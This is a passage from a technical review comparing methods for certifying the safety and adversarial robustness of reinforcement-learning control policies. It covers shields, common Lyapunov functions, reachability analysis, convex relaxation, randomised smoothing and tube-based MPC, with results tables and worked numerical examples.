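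The proof also assumes that the predictions stay close to a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 samples per predicted step. The tests rejected normality at 13 of 21 steps in one obstacle-avoidance task and at 13 of 20 in the analysis for three harder ones. Tests with this many samples can detect even small deviations, but small deviations matter most in the far tails of the distribution, which a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 depends on.

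The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the probability of staying safe at the end of training. The two comparison methods, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) and PPO with a penalty on violations, limit violations only on average.

| Task | Shielded policy | CPO | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
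| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield eliminated most of the reward on the cart-pole but little or none on the mountain car. It also failed to prevent some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was accurate.

The Hopper result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, and the linear backup controller earned all the reward by keeping it upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set for such a robot. Computing that set also requires a model, so even a method that learns the dynamics during operation needs some knowledge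 of them beforehand.

The shield is also far too slow to balance a real pole. On the cart-pole, choosing one action took from 0.7 seconds with a horizon of 5 steps to 6.5 seconds with a horizon of 100. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the Gaussian process to become computationally demanding above about 20 state variables.

### One Lyapunov function for many controllers

Restricting a policy's choices avoids the need to check its actions during operation. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) train a policy that controls a quadcopter by selecting from a table of fixed-gain feedback controllers instead of commanding the motors directly. Each controller in the table stabilises the quadcopter.

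A system that switches between stable controllers can be unstable. Suppose one controller gives e1+ = 2e2 and e2+ = 0, while another gives e1+ = 0 and e2+ = 2e1. Each removes any error within two steps if it stays active. But if the policy alternates between them, the error (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling at each step.

A *common Lyapunov function* rules this out. The engineer looks for a single function V = eᵀPe that decreases under every controller in the table. For closed-loop matrices A1, …, AM in continuous time, the condition is

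AiᵀP + PAi ≤ −Q for every i,

where P and Q are symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, and ≤ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. V doesn't jump when the policy switches, because the state doesn't jump and V stays the same. Any sequence of choices therefore keeps the error in the same ellipsoid V ≤ ρ, even if the policy chooses at random.

The paper of April 2026 doesn't establish this. Its proof gives each controller its own matrix P and therefore its own ellipsoid, so an error inside one ellipsoid may be outside another after a switch. The simulations were still encouraging, though. Tsai and colleagues simulated 40 flights with each of four selection rules, and none violated a limit. Random selection switched controllers 987 times per ten-second flight, compared with 27 times for the trained policy, and earned a lower average reward (−2,353 compared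 with −1,873).

In September, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, found a single matrix P that works for all 81 controllers in a library, with an error of 14 components. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, chooses a controller every 0.1 seconds. Ordinary test flights started at no more than about 0.1% of the certified level ρ, so they barely tested the certificate. The team therefore ran another 700 simulations from states at 5% to 90% of ρ, and the error never left the ellipsoid.

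Certification restricts the library to a narrow range of controllers. Their responses to position errors are at most 20% slower or faster than the central design's. When Tsai and colleagues widened the range to 40% slower and 60% faster, every controller was still stable on its own, but they found no common P. Another kind of certificate might cover the wider library, since a quadratic V is sufficient but not necessary. Within the certified library, learning reduced the average hover error by only 2.4 millimetres (18%) compared with the central controller alone, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres.

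The guarantee also assumes an exact model, no delays and no saturated motors. It doesn't cover wind, because its only disturbance term comes from the reference trajectory. The next table shows simulations that violate these assumptions. Each cell gives the share of flights that stayed safe, followed by the share that reached the target on time.

| Condition | Central controller | Policy with certified library | Policy with wider library |
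|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Model errors | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, model errors, noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

The delay results could reflect the common certificate, but they could also reflect the faster controllers in the wider library, since fast feedback generally tolerates less delay. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe, including those that used only certified controllers.

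### Reachable sets of the trained network

Verification analyses the trained policy together with a model of the system, without changing the policy. *Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states and computes every state the closed loop can reach next. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) defines the next set as the states f(x, π(x), w) for every x in the current set and every w in W. Repeating this for K steps produces a tube for the RL policy with no reference controller or backup.

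Computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural networks, so software computes larger sets that contain them. The excess can grow quickly. In the scalar system with u = −0.7x, suppose |x| ≤ 0.2. A careless calculation bounds 1.2x by 0.24 and the action by 0.14, then adds the disturbance bound of 0.1 to get 0.48. The true bound is 0.2, because the action always opposes the state. Repeating the careless calculation for ten steps gives a bound of about 190, although the real state stays within ±0.2.

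Better methods keep track of how the action depends on the state. Zonotopes do this exactly for linear operations and approximately for the nonlinear parts of a network. Dividing the initial set into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that this can require exponentially many verification runs in the worst case. The same survey identifies loose bounds as the main difficulty. If a computed set crosses a limit, the engineer can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the calculation is too coarse.

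Assessments of how well reachability analysis scales depend on what it is compared with. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as a scalable way to verify learned policies. But *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls computing reachable sets intractable for long trajectories, even approximately. Policies with memory are even harder to verify because their memory adds variables to the state.

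### Training the policy for smaller sets

Engineers can train a policy to be easier to verify. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) give the policy a set of possible observations at each step, covering every observation error up to a chosen size. They compute a zonotope that contains all the resulting actions and penalise its width while also training for reward. Ordinary adversarial training uses individual bad observations and may miss others.

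In a navigation task, small observation errors made a conventionally trained policy hit an obstacle, while Wendl and colleagues used reachability analysis to prove that the new policy avoided it. Across their tests, they could verify policies for observation errors up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. The final proof still requires a model of the dynamics, because the width of the action set alone doesn't determine where the system goes.

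A narrower action set can even increase the drift. In the scalar system, observation errors of up to 0.1 change the action by up to 0.07 with a gain of −0.7, but only by up to 0.03 with a gain of −0.3. The weaker gain also corrects the state less, so it multiplies the drift by 0.9 at each step instead of 0.5. With the usual disturbance of 0.1, the cap on the drift rises from 0.34 to 1.3. The reward has to keep the policy responsive enough to prevent this, and checking whether it did requires analyzing the whole loop.

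For policies that act on camera images, even the action set is difficult to compute. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the large network that processes the image and propagates sets only through the smaller network behind it. It then uses conformal calibration on whole runs to obtain a probabilistic bound on how far the actions deviate when the camera moves. Set-based training reduced this bound in manipulation tasks without harming performance, but the bound does not cover the robot's drift.

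### A Lyapunov function checked by a network verifier

A Lyapunov function avoids the growth of reachable sets over time, because it requires a proof for only one step. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, represent both the controller and V as neural networks. For every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ, they require

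V(x+) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with x+ also in the box,

where κ is a positive constant. If this holds, every trajectory starting in that region converges to the target, however long it runs.

SOS programming can't check the condition for typical networks because they aren't polynomials. A *network verifier* instead replaces each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds and combines them into a bound on the worst violation. If the bound is too loose, the verifier divides the box and checks each part. Shi and colleagues minimise the same bounds and divide the difficult regions during training. Earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples, which removed known violations but left the networks hard to verify.

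They compared the two approaches on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane:

| Controller's information | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, new method | Size of proven region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times larger |
| Sensor outputs and an estimator | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times larger |

A planar quadrotor normally has six state variables: two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. Dividing each into ten intervals gives a million boxes. A quadrotor in three dimensions has twelve variables, which gives a trillion. Dividing only the difficult regions reduces the number of boxes, but existing work of this kind mostly concerns systems with few state variables.

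The proof assumes known dynamics and no disturbance. An engineer could account for a disturbance by bounding how much it can raise V in a single step. If that bound is b, V follows the same recursion as the size of a nonlinear tube, with a cap of b/κ. This works only if b/κ is less than ρ and the disturbance can't push the state out of the box. With κ = 0.01, a disturbance that can raise V by 1% of ρ per step brings the cap to ρ, which is too large.

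Shi and colleagues also didn't use reinforcement learning. They trained the controller together with V to satisfy the condition. Their results show that a neural controller can have such a proof, but don't show that an ordinary RL policy will. An engineer could freeze an RL policy and search only for V, but no valid V exists if the policy doesn't stabilise the system.

### Whose drift the guarantee bounds

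If random choices replaced the trained policy, the guarantees of the tube-based check and the shield would still hold, because they depend on the models and the backup controller. Both methods bound the state by overriding the policy. The controller library bounds the error by limiting what the policy can choose, and the simulated flights with random switching suggest that its guarantee would also hold.

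Reachability analysis and the verification of a Lyapunov function would have to be redone, because their proofs depend on how the trained network responds. Only these two methods can bound the drift under the RL policy itself. They can also fail for a policy that works well in practice, either because its feedback doesn't contract errors or because the computed bounds are too loose. A shield can still protect such a system, but it sometimes replaces the policy's actions, and for Hopper it replaces all of them.

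## Certificates computed without a model of the dynamics

The proofs in the previous section follow the state from one step to the next, so they need a model of the system. Researchers who study adversarial attacks on neural networks use *model-free certificates*, which require only the policy, or the policy and a set of sampled episodes. Most of these certificates concern observation errors. To cover the worst case, the researchers assume an attacker chooses the errors within a stated *budget*.

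### Bounding the change in one action

Zhang and colleagues compute per-step certificates with *convex relaxation*, the technique behind the network verifiers described earlier. It gives a range that contains every output the network can produce for a set of observations, and takes only a few times as long as computing a single action.

In a video game, the network assigns a value to each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. If the relaxation shows that no error within the budget can raise another action's value above the chosen action's, the policy's action cannot change. With continuous actions, an error almost always changes the action somewhat, so the certificate is a number U such that ‖π(x + ν) − π(x)‖ ≤ U for every allowed error ν.

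Ordinary training rarely produces a network with useful certificates. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on these bounds during training. They then tested the policies on four Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255, which is one brightness level in a standard image:

| Game | Decisions with a certificate | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
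| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

The conventionally trained policies had no certified decisions. Under attack, their score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. The new training lowered the Freeway score without attack from 34 to 30.

A missing certificate doesn't mean a policy is vulnerable. In RoadRunner, the attack didn't lower the score, although more than half of the decisions had no certificate. A Pong policy trained against sampled attacks, without the relaxation, also kept its full score under attack, yet none of its decisions had a certificate. Either the bounds were too loose or the attacks were too weak, and the experiment doesn't show which.

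### From one action to a whole episode

The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode. In the Pong tests, observation errors within the budget couldn't change any action, so they couldn't change the return. This guarantee covers only the tested episodes, because a different random start leads to different images, and each image needs its own certificate.

If n decisions lack a certificate and each has m possible actions, finding the worst return requires running m^n episodes. (The appendix by Zhang and colleagues prints this as n^m.) At BankHeist's rate, 16 decisions in 1,000 lack a certificate, and with two possible actions for each, that means 65,536 episodes. At RoadRunner's rate, 525 in 1,000 lack one, which means about 10^158 episodes. Both counts are minimums, since changing an action leads to new images, where more decisions may lack a certificate.

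When actions are continuous, the alternatives cannot all be tried individually, so one would have to bound the reward and the next state for every action in U. This is a reachability problem and requires a model. Zhang and colleagues consider it hard for all but the simplest systems and leave it to future work.

They do prove one bound on the loss of expected return without a model. It uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The loss is at most α times the largest such distance that an observation error can cause between the policy's action distributions, where

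α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward in magnitude,

and γ is the discount factor, by which the weight of a reward shrinks for every step of delay. For γ = 0.99, α is about 20,000 times the largest reward. But two returns can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the theorem gives information only if no error changes any action probability by more than about 1%. This has to hold at every state, including states the policy never visits. For a policy that always picks one discrete action, the distance is either 0 or 1, and the bound is then either zero or useless. The theorem was still useful as the justification for the training penalty.

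### Certified radii from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* averages the network's output over many noisy copies of the observation. The average changes slowly with the observation even if the network's output changes abruptly. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies this to policies that choose the action with the highest value. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, averages each action's value and takes the action with the highest average.

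Rescale the values so that the lowest possible is 0 and the highest is 1, and let Q1 and Q2 be the averages for the best and second-best actions. The choice then stays the same for every observation error whose Euclidean length is below the *certified radius*

r = (σ/2)[Ψ⁻¹(Q1) − Ψ⁻¹(Q2)],

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If Q1 = 0.8 and Q2 = 0.5, the radius is 0.42σ. But a single action rarely decides a game, so the two values may be much closer. With 0.52 and 0.50, the radius is only 0.025σ. Raising σ increases the radius directly but also makes the actions harder to distinguish. Freeway policies tolerated noise of up to σ = 1, while values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited Pong. At σ = 0.03, Q-values of 0.52 and 0.50 give a radius of 0.00075, less than a fifth of one brightness level on a single pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84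 image by one level produces an error of length 0.33.

Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods. The largest radii came from RadialRL, which trains against worst-case errors, in Freeway and from the relaxation-based training of Zhang and colleagues in Pong. The radius in Pong rose and fell periodically during the game.

The formula needs the lowest and highest possible values, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a sample of states. They then clip the network's output to that range, so a wrong estimate may make the policy worse but doesn't invalidate the radius. The averages come from a finite number of noise samples, so each radius holds only with a stated confidence, and the confidence that all radii in an episode hold is lower.

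### Bounding the return by smoothing whole episodes

Wu and colleagues also bound the return. They add new noise with standard deviation σ to every observation during an episode and let the policy act on the noisy values. An attacker who can add an error of length ε to each of H observations shifts the whole sequence of noise values by at most ε√H. If σ is large compared with this shift, the noisy sequences with and without the attack have almost the same distribution. Every event, such as a return below 100, therefore has almost the same probability under attack, whatever the dynamics are. The engineer only has to run the system many times without an attack and record the returns. If those runs take place in a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator.

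Let s = ε√H/σ be the shift measured in standard deviations. The theorems in *CROP* guarantee that the attack lowers the average return by at most 0.80s times the range of possible returns, and that the median return under attack is at least the Ψ(−s) quantile of the returns without it. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derive the total variation distance for such a shift, 2Ψ(s/2) − 1. This also limits the loss of average return and is at most half as large as the first bound. For an episode of 200 steps:

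| Error per step, ε/σ | Loss of average return, *CROP* | Loss from total variation | Median under attack at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 6% | 44th percentile |
| 0.05 | 56% | 28% | 24th percentile |
| 0.1 | No bound | 52% | 8th percentile |
| 0.2 | No bound | 84% | 0.2nd percentile |

Each loss is a fraction of the range of possible returns. In the experiments, the bound on the median was much tighter than *CROP*'s bound on the average.

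These guarantees cover a closed loop and don't require a model. But they apply to the policy with added noise, which may perform worse than the original. They also weaken as episodes get longer, because the shift grows with √H even if the feedback corrects every error.

A third method in *CROP* searches through the episodes that an attacker could cause. It computes how large an error has to be before each alternative action becomes possible, then follows every branch within the budget and reports the lowest return. Over a wide range of budgets, this bound equalled the return under an actual attack, so no better bound exists for those budgets. In Pong, the method gave non-zero bounds only for small σ and small budgets. It works only if the environment is deterministic, and in practice it needs a simulator to explore the branches. The simulator is itself a model of the dynamics, although the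 engineer doesn't need equations for them.

### Attackers who react to the episode

The whole-episode theorems in *CROP* assume that the attacker fixes all errors in advance. Real observation errors often depend on where the system is, as when a camera faces the sun at one end of a room. *Policy smoothing*, introduced by Kumar, Levine and Feizi in 2021, allows the attacker to choose each error after seeing the episode so far. A budget limits the Euclidean length of all errors in the episode taken together, so an error of 0.1 at each of 200 steps uses a budget of 1.41. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the proof transforms any such attacker into one who uses the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. The normal distribution then gives the bound directly.

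Kumar and colleagues bound the probability that the return exceeds each of a series of thresholds, which discards information about returns between them. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) avoid this by finding the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the attack-free distribution. Convex duality reduces this search to an optimisation over two numbers. They run 1,000 noisy episodes to choose the two numbers, then 10,000 more to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence. In CartPole and Freeway, their bounds were higher than those of policy smoothing at larger budgets, although the advantage shrank as σ grew. To cover attacks that replace some of the policy's actions, they also make the policy pick its worst action at random times.

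Mu et al. and Li et al. both assume that the attacker uses the whole budget at the first step. A theorem by Kumar et al. justifies this when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the errors. It also covers a limit on the sum of absolute errors, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length. But Li et al. state their result for all p-norms with finite p, and above p = 2 the attacker gains by spreading the errors out. For p = 4, equal errors over 100 steps reach a Euclidean length 3.2 times the budget, so a certificate based on the first step alone could be wrong. Li et al. use only p = 1 and p = 2 in their experiments. They also correct the 2023 formula for p = 1, which as printed gives a distance of 0.32 for a budget of zero.

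An average return can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore bound the *exponential utility* of the return R,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

which for small β is close to the average minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose that one policy earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and another always earns 0.9. With β = −0.6, the first has a utility of 0.87 and the second keeps 0.9.

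The experiments used policies trained with different values of β for a lunar lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, even on the ordinary average. For the lander, the bound improved as β fell to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. The machine example suggests why. A repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one, so a risk-averse policy repairs earlier, and a small error in the measured wear is less likely to change its decision. An extremely risk-averse policy repairs so early that the extra cost outweighs this benefit.

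The advantage was clearest at large budgets, where it is hardest to interpret. The lander's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.25, the total variation distance is already 0.99, so the bound is close to the policy's lowest possible return. Above that budget, the comparison mostly reflects how bad each policy's worst episodes are, and depends very little on how the policy responds to observation errors.

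### One policy on two plants

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*. Take the policy u = −0.7x and an observation error of at most 0.1. The per-step certificate is an action error of at most 0.07, whatever the plant. Now run this policy on two plants without any other disturbance. With exact observations, x+ = 1.2x + u becomes x+ = 0.5x, whereas x+ = 1.8x + u becomes x+ = 1.1x. The observation error adds up to 0.07 at every step:

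| Steps | Largest drift, x+ = 1.2x + u | Largest drift, x+ = 1.8x + u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 4.01 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 81.5 |

A calculation that uses only the policy gives the same answer for both plants, so a drift bound that is valid for both must be at least 81.5 after 50 steps. For plants of the form x+ = ax + u, the drift after two steps can reach 0.07(1 + |a − 0.7|), which grows without limit as a increases, so the policy alone implies no finite bound even over two steps. A tighter relaxation wouldn't help, because 0.07 is already exact.

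A controller can have a better per-step certificate and still perform worse, as the weaker gain of −0.3 showed earlier. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states and two actions. The policy that is best with correct observations earns 100, but an attacker can reduce this to 0. Choosing at random in every state earns 50 with or without the attack.

The argument has one exception. If a certificate shows that observation errors don't change any action, as in the Pong tests, those errors cause no drift on any plant. But the certificates cover only the observations in the tested episodes, and a disturbance can move the system to states that produce other observations.

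Whole-episode smoothing can distinguish the two plants because it runs them. An engineer could also use it to bound the state by giving an episode a return of 1 if the state stays within its limits and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the probability that the state stays within its limits. Over 50 steps, observation errors of 0.1 per step have a combined ℓ2 norm of 0.71. If σ is also 0.71 and 99.9% of noisy episodes stay within the limits, at least 98.2% still do under attack.

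On the second plant, almost no noisy episodes would pass, because the noise gives the state a standard deviation of about 127 after 50 steps. On the first plant, the standard deviation is 0.57, so the limits would have to be about ±2.4 for 99.9% of episodes to pass. The tube argument, which uses the model, bounds the drift by 0.14 for the same observation errors, with no added noise.

### Combining a per-step bound with a tube

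A tube can convert a per-step certificate's bound on the action error into a bound on the drift that the error causes. The engineer uses the policy with exact observations as the reference controller. The action error is then d = π(x + ν) − π(x), and the certificate bounds its size by U. The engineer enlarges the disturbance set to account for d and computes the tube as for any other action error.

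On the first plant, with the usual disturbance of up to 0.1, this gives the same half-width of 0.34 as before. The calculation also works in reverse, to find how accurate the sensor must be. If the state and input must both stay within ±1 and the nominal state rests at the origin, the policy can tolerate observation errors of up to 0.51.

The combination works only if the closed loop with exact observations contracts errors. On the second plant it doesn't, so the tube widens without limit. No per-step certificate can establish contraction, because contraction depends on the plant. The engineer needs a model and a proof that the loop contracts, using, for example, a common contraction rate or a Lyapunov function.

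As with any action error, the bound must hold throughout the tube. Suppose the policy has a slope of −0.7 for |x| ≤ 0.3 and −1.5 beyond. Without disturbances the state stays near the origin, where an observation error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.07. Setting U = 0.07 gives a tube with a half-width of 0.34, which includes states where the same error can change the action by 0.15. With U = 0.15, the half-width becomes (0.1 + 0.15)/0.5 = 0.5, and the bound holds everywhere in this wider tube, which completes the proof. In general, the engineer guesses U, computes the tube and checks the policy over all of it, then repeats with a larger U if the check fails. If each increase in U widens the tube enough to violate the new bound, the process never produces a valid tube.

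Convex relaxation can check whole regions, but it becomes impractical with many state variables, as do the network verifiers described earlier. Smoothing avoids this check. If every action lies between −1 and 1, the policy's average action under noise with σ = 0.2 changes by at most about 0.39 when the observation changes by 0.1. This bound follows from the total variation formula and holds at every state for any network. It is much looser than 0.07, though, and computing the average takes many network evaluations at every step. The engineer also has to prove contraction for the averaged policy, which may respond to errors more weakly than the original.

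Published methods combine these parts in related ways. Alsmeier and colleagues propagate a bound on the action error through a growing tube, but they define that error as the difference between the network's action and an MPC's. Wendl and colleagues apply reachability analysis to the observation errors, the network and the model together. This can give a tighter result, because a separate bound U discards how the action error depends on the state.

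### What each method requires and guarantees

| Method | Model | Error bound set in advance | Contracting feedback | Slack in the limits | State measurement | Samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step certificate | No | Observation error | No | No | No | None for relaxation, noise samples for smoothing | One action stays the same or changes by at most a stated amount |
| Whole-episode smoothing | No, but a plant or simulator to run | Observation error | No | No | No | About 10,000 episodes | Lower bound on the noisy policy's return, with stated confidence |
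| Tube MPC | Yes | Disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes, or an estimator | None | State and input stay within their limits at every step |
| SOS funnel | Yes, polynomial | Disturbance, if included | Not at every moment | Yes, around obstacles and for inputs | Yes | None | State stays in the funnel until the trajectory ends |
| Certified imitation | Yes | Action error and disturbance | Yes, or a short horizon | Yes | Yes | Millions of states | The MPC's guarantee, wherever the action error stays within its bound |
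| Learned tube | Only a simple one for planning | No | Yes, for a narrow tube | Yes | Yes | From about 100 runs for calibration to hundreds of thousands for training | Error stays in the tube for a stated share of steps or runs |

Bounding the return can be easier with a model than Zhang and colleagues found without one. If the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state and action, a tube bounds the loss in reward at every step. For a cost of |x| on the first plant, observation errors of up to 0.1 can add at most 0.14 per step, or 7 over 50 steps. A game score that jumps when a ball crosses a line has no such multiple, but smoothing handles it easily.

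Tubes also can't handle image observations directly. They need a bound on the observation error in the units of the state, such as centimetres, while a camera produces pixels. Convex relaxation and smoothing work on the pixels directly, which is why the Atari policies could be certified. But a small bound on pixel changes covers sensor noise and deliberate tampering better than it covers drift. If a robot drifts by five centimetres, many pixels can change by far more than 1/255, and a certificate for the image at the planned position then doesn't apply at the actual one.

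To certify an image-based policy throughout a tube, the engineer would need to bound its actions for every image the camera could take from any state in the tube. This requires a model of the camera and the scene as well as the dynamics. The usual alternative is to estimate the state from the image and treat the estimation error as ν. Tube methods for noisy measurements then apply, but the bound on ν typically comes from test images, so like any other bound estimated from data, it may not hold when the lighting or the surroundings change.
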